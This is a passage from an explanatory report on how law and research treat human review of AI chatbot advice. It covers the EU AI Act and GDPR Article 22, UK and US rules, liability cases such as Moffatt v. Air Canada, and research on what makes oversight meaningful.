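General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. This could bring some popular chatbots under the Act, for instance because employers could use them to screen applicants. But answering a consumer's question about a pension is not a listed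 use, so it is unclear how much the classification would protect that consumer. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

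Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what people actually do. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an article by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A decision still counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply the machine's result without influencing it, but Article 22 does not apply if they weigh other factors before deciding.

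In 2023, the Court of Justice extended this to some recommendations. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. This resembles the earlier example of an eligibility worker who always follows an AI tool's suggestions.

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful, but regulators can still impose large penalties. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings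 stayed low. The Dutch regulator announced the fine in October 2026, and Uber has appealed.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, it has allowed them more widely as long as organisations provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), people can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In the EU, an early compromise text among member states left out a proposal to weaken Article 22, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports.

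Neither version helps someone who acts on a chatbot's advice, because the law treats the decision as their own. Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does just enough for the review to count as meaningful, since the rule then no longer applies. The AI Act removes most of this incentive. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

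### American rules for licensed professionals

American brokerage firms are responsible for what they tell customers, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, confirmed in 2024 that its rules on supervision and communications cover AI-generated text, including text from chatbots. Under FINRA Rule 2210, a qualified supervisor must generally approve a message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Firms must supervise messages that go to 25 or fewer, but need not approve each one in advance. Because a chatbot often writes a new answer for each customer, much of its output may not need advance approval.

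Several states have passed laws on AI in health care and therapy.

| Law | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Health providers must label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | Companies may not present an AI as able to provide mental health care |
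| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Therapists may not let AI conduct therapy with clients, and must review and approve any treatment plan it writes |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use |
| California AB 489 | January 2026 | An AI may not suggest that its advice comes from a licensed health professional |

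These laws require review mainly from professionals. The Nevada law and California's AB 489 restrict how companies present an AI, so a general chatbot can probably discuss depression in those states if it isn't presented as a therapist, either by its maker or in its own replies. Illinois goes further and bars anyone from offering therapy to the public without a licensed professional, but it may be hard to tell when an ordinary conversation about low mood becomes therapy.

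California's AB 3030 lets a doctor who reviews an AI-written draft send it without the label. If the review misses a mistake, as often happened in the simulation described earlier, the patient receives faulty advice without learning that an AI wrote it.

### Companies that answered for their chatbots

The best-known ruling on chatbot advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the discount. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and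 fees.

The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision binds no other court, but lawyers elsewhere study it. For example, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses it to discuss whether South African companies could be liable for their chatbots.

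*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a German court reached a similar conclusion on 9 June 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The Regional Court of Munich held that the summaries were Google's own statements and that the company was directly liable for them.

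Telling users to check an answer therefore may not protect an operator in court. The experiments support the courts on this point, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online did no better than if they had accepted every answer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that insurers and regulators are also making businesses pay for answers that chatbots invent.

Still, both rulings are narrow. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own fares to a customer, and the airline could easily have known the truth. In Munich, the claimants were the companies the summaries had defamed, not readers who had acted on bad advice.

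A Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to that question. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says it led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the blood supply to the lungs. In a typical negligence claim, he would have to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure caused the delay. Causation can be hard to prove because people put off seeing a doctor for many reasons.

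### What British consumers lose without a regulated adviser

A client who gets wrong advice about pension tax from a regulated adviser can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme might pay instead. Someone who gets the same advice from a general chatbot can complain to the company that runs it, or sue, but normally can't use the ombudsman or the compensation scheme.

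Mykuliak (2026), in *The AI advice gap*, says AI financial advice has "no regulator, no safety net". That is fair for a general chatbot's answers but too sweeping for tools deployed specifically to give financial advice, which the FCA would probably regulate.

A regulated adviser can protect a client even without making an AI's advice more accurate. If the adviser uses a chatbot and then recommends a pension, the adviser's firm has given the advice and must answer for it. A friend who passes on the same recommendation offers no such protection.

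### Does a human check shift the blame?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argued in 2022 that human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. Most people could not do what the policies expected of them. The policies still gave agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human reviewer would supposedly catch the mistakes. When the reviewer missed them, the blame could fall on that person instead of on those who had bought or built the system.

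Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying manually at high altitude lost control. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had shaped their role.

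In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatments, but only one has doctors review the plans. Patients may trust that hospital more even if its plans are no better. Similarly, customers in the German bank experiment followed the same advice more often when a banker was involved. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

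However, when there is a named person, a client harmed by advice can ask them for an explanation, supply a missing fact and get a mistake corrected without going to court. People may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors from automation bias. Having to justify a decision to someone is a different kind of pressure from the small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered, which had no such effect.

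Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on what they could have done. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes an attorney who relied on inaccurate and fictitious case citations in three court filings. A federal judge barred the attorney from the case and ordered them to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. The penalty seems reasonable because a lawyer can look up a case before citing it. Blaming the staff who review debt cases in Los Angeles seems less fair, because only the court can give them enough time to check every file properly.

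The reviewer can therefore be accountable for explaining the advice and correcting it, while the organisation compensates the client and answers for the working conditions. Many legal systems already make employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, although a reviewer can still lose a job or a licence. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit their plans for democratic review, before they adopt an algorithm. This would delay some useful systems but prevent agencies from relying on untested checks.

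### What a reviewer needs

In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The AEPD's article has a similar list for automated decisions and adds practical requirements such as time.

Power means being able to change the outcome before it affects anyone. AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a prediction that an inmate will reoffend but has no authority to change it. An adviser who sees a chatbot's answer only after the client has acted on it also lacks this power.

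The relevant facts include the person's circumstances, the system's limits and any information it did not use. A doctor who sees only a draft reply cannot tell whether the AI missed something in the patient's records. The AEPD also expects reviewers to have training in the subject, because someone who doesn't understand a diagnosis cannot challenge it.

Simple arithmetic can show whether reviewers have enough time. AEPD describes a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which works out at about 21 pages a minute. At the Los Angeles court, staff would have to read almost 14 pages a minute to finish an average file in the time they have.

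Even an honest reviewer can have the wrong motives. An organisation that has paid for an AI system may discourage staff from questioning it, or limit how many of its results they can reject. Reviewers may also put their employer first, like the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed. An adviser who earns commission has a similar conflict when a chatbot recommends the product that pays the most.

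These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The doctors in the Pakistani trial could reject ChatGPT's recommendations and had training and more than 12 minutes per case, but the errors planted in the recommendations still lowered their scores. An organisation can list its reviewers' powers and working hours in a policy document, but it has to test the reviewers on real or planted errors to find out how many they catch.

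### AlgorithmWatch's guidelines

In June 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign organisation, published a practical procedure for politicians and officials who use chatbots. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, want each piece of work to have one named owner and a different person who checks how the owner used the chatbot. The owner keeps a short record that answers three questions:

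- What did the chatbot contribute, and where did it influence the work?
- What did the owner accept, and what did they treat with scepticism?
- Did the owner consider other ways of framing the issue, and how?

The checker sends the work back if the record does not show that the owner challenged the chatbot's answers. Helming and Marsh call approval without such evidence rubber-stamping. They want a single owner because several reviewers may each assume that someone else will catch a problem.

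The procedure is meant to find bias as well as factual errors. A chatbot asked for the best way to reduce traffic jams might recommend charging drivers because that is efficient, or expanding public transport because that is fair. The facts can support either answer, so checking them would not reveal that the chatbot had chosen a goal for the user. Helming and Marsh suggest repeating the question with a different stated concern or audience and comparing the results. A debt adviser, for example, could ask about the same loan first as the borrower and then as the lender. If several colleagues get similar answers, they should treat the similarity as a sign of shared influence rather than independent agreement.

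The procedure suits a policy paper better than a four-minute answer to a client. Helming and Marsh do not require it every time someone uses a chatbot, and an advice service might use it only for its most consequential cases. They do not report testing whether it catches more problems. Staff could fill in the record as a formality or describe their reasoning inaccurately. But if advice later harms someone, the record could help an investigator work out whether the owner ignored a warning sign or never had a realistic chance to see one.
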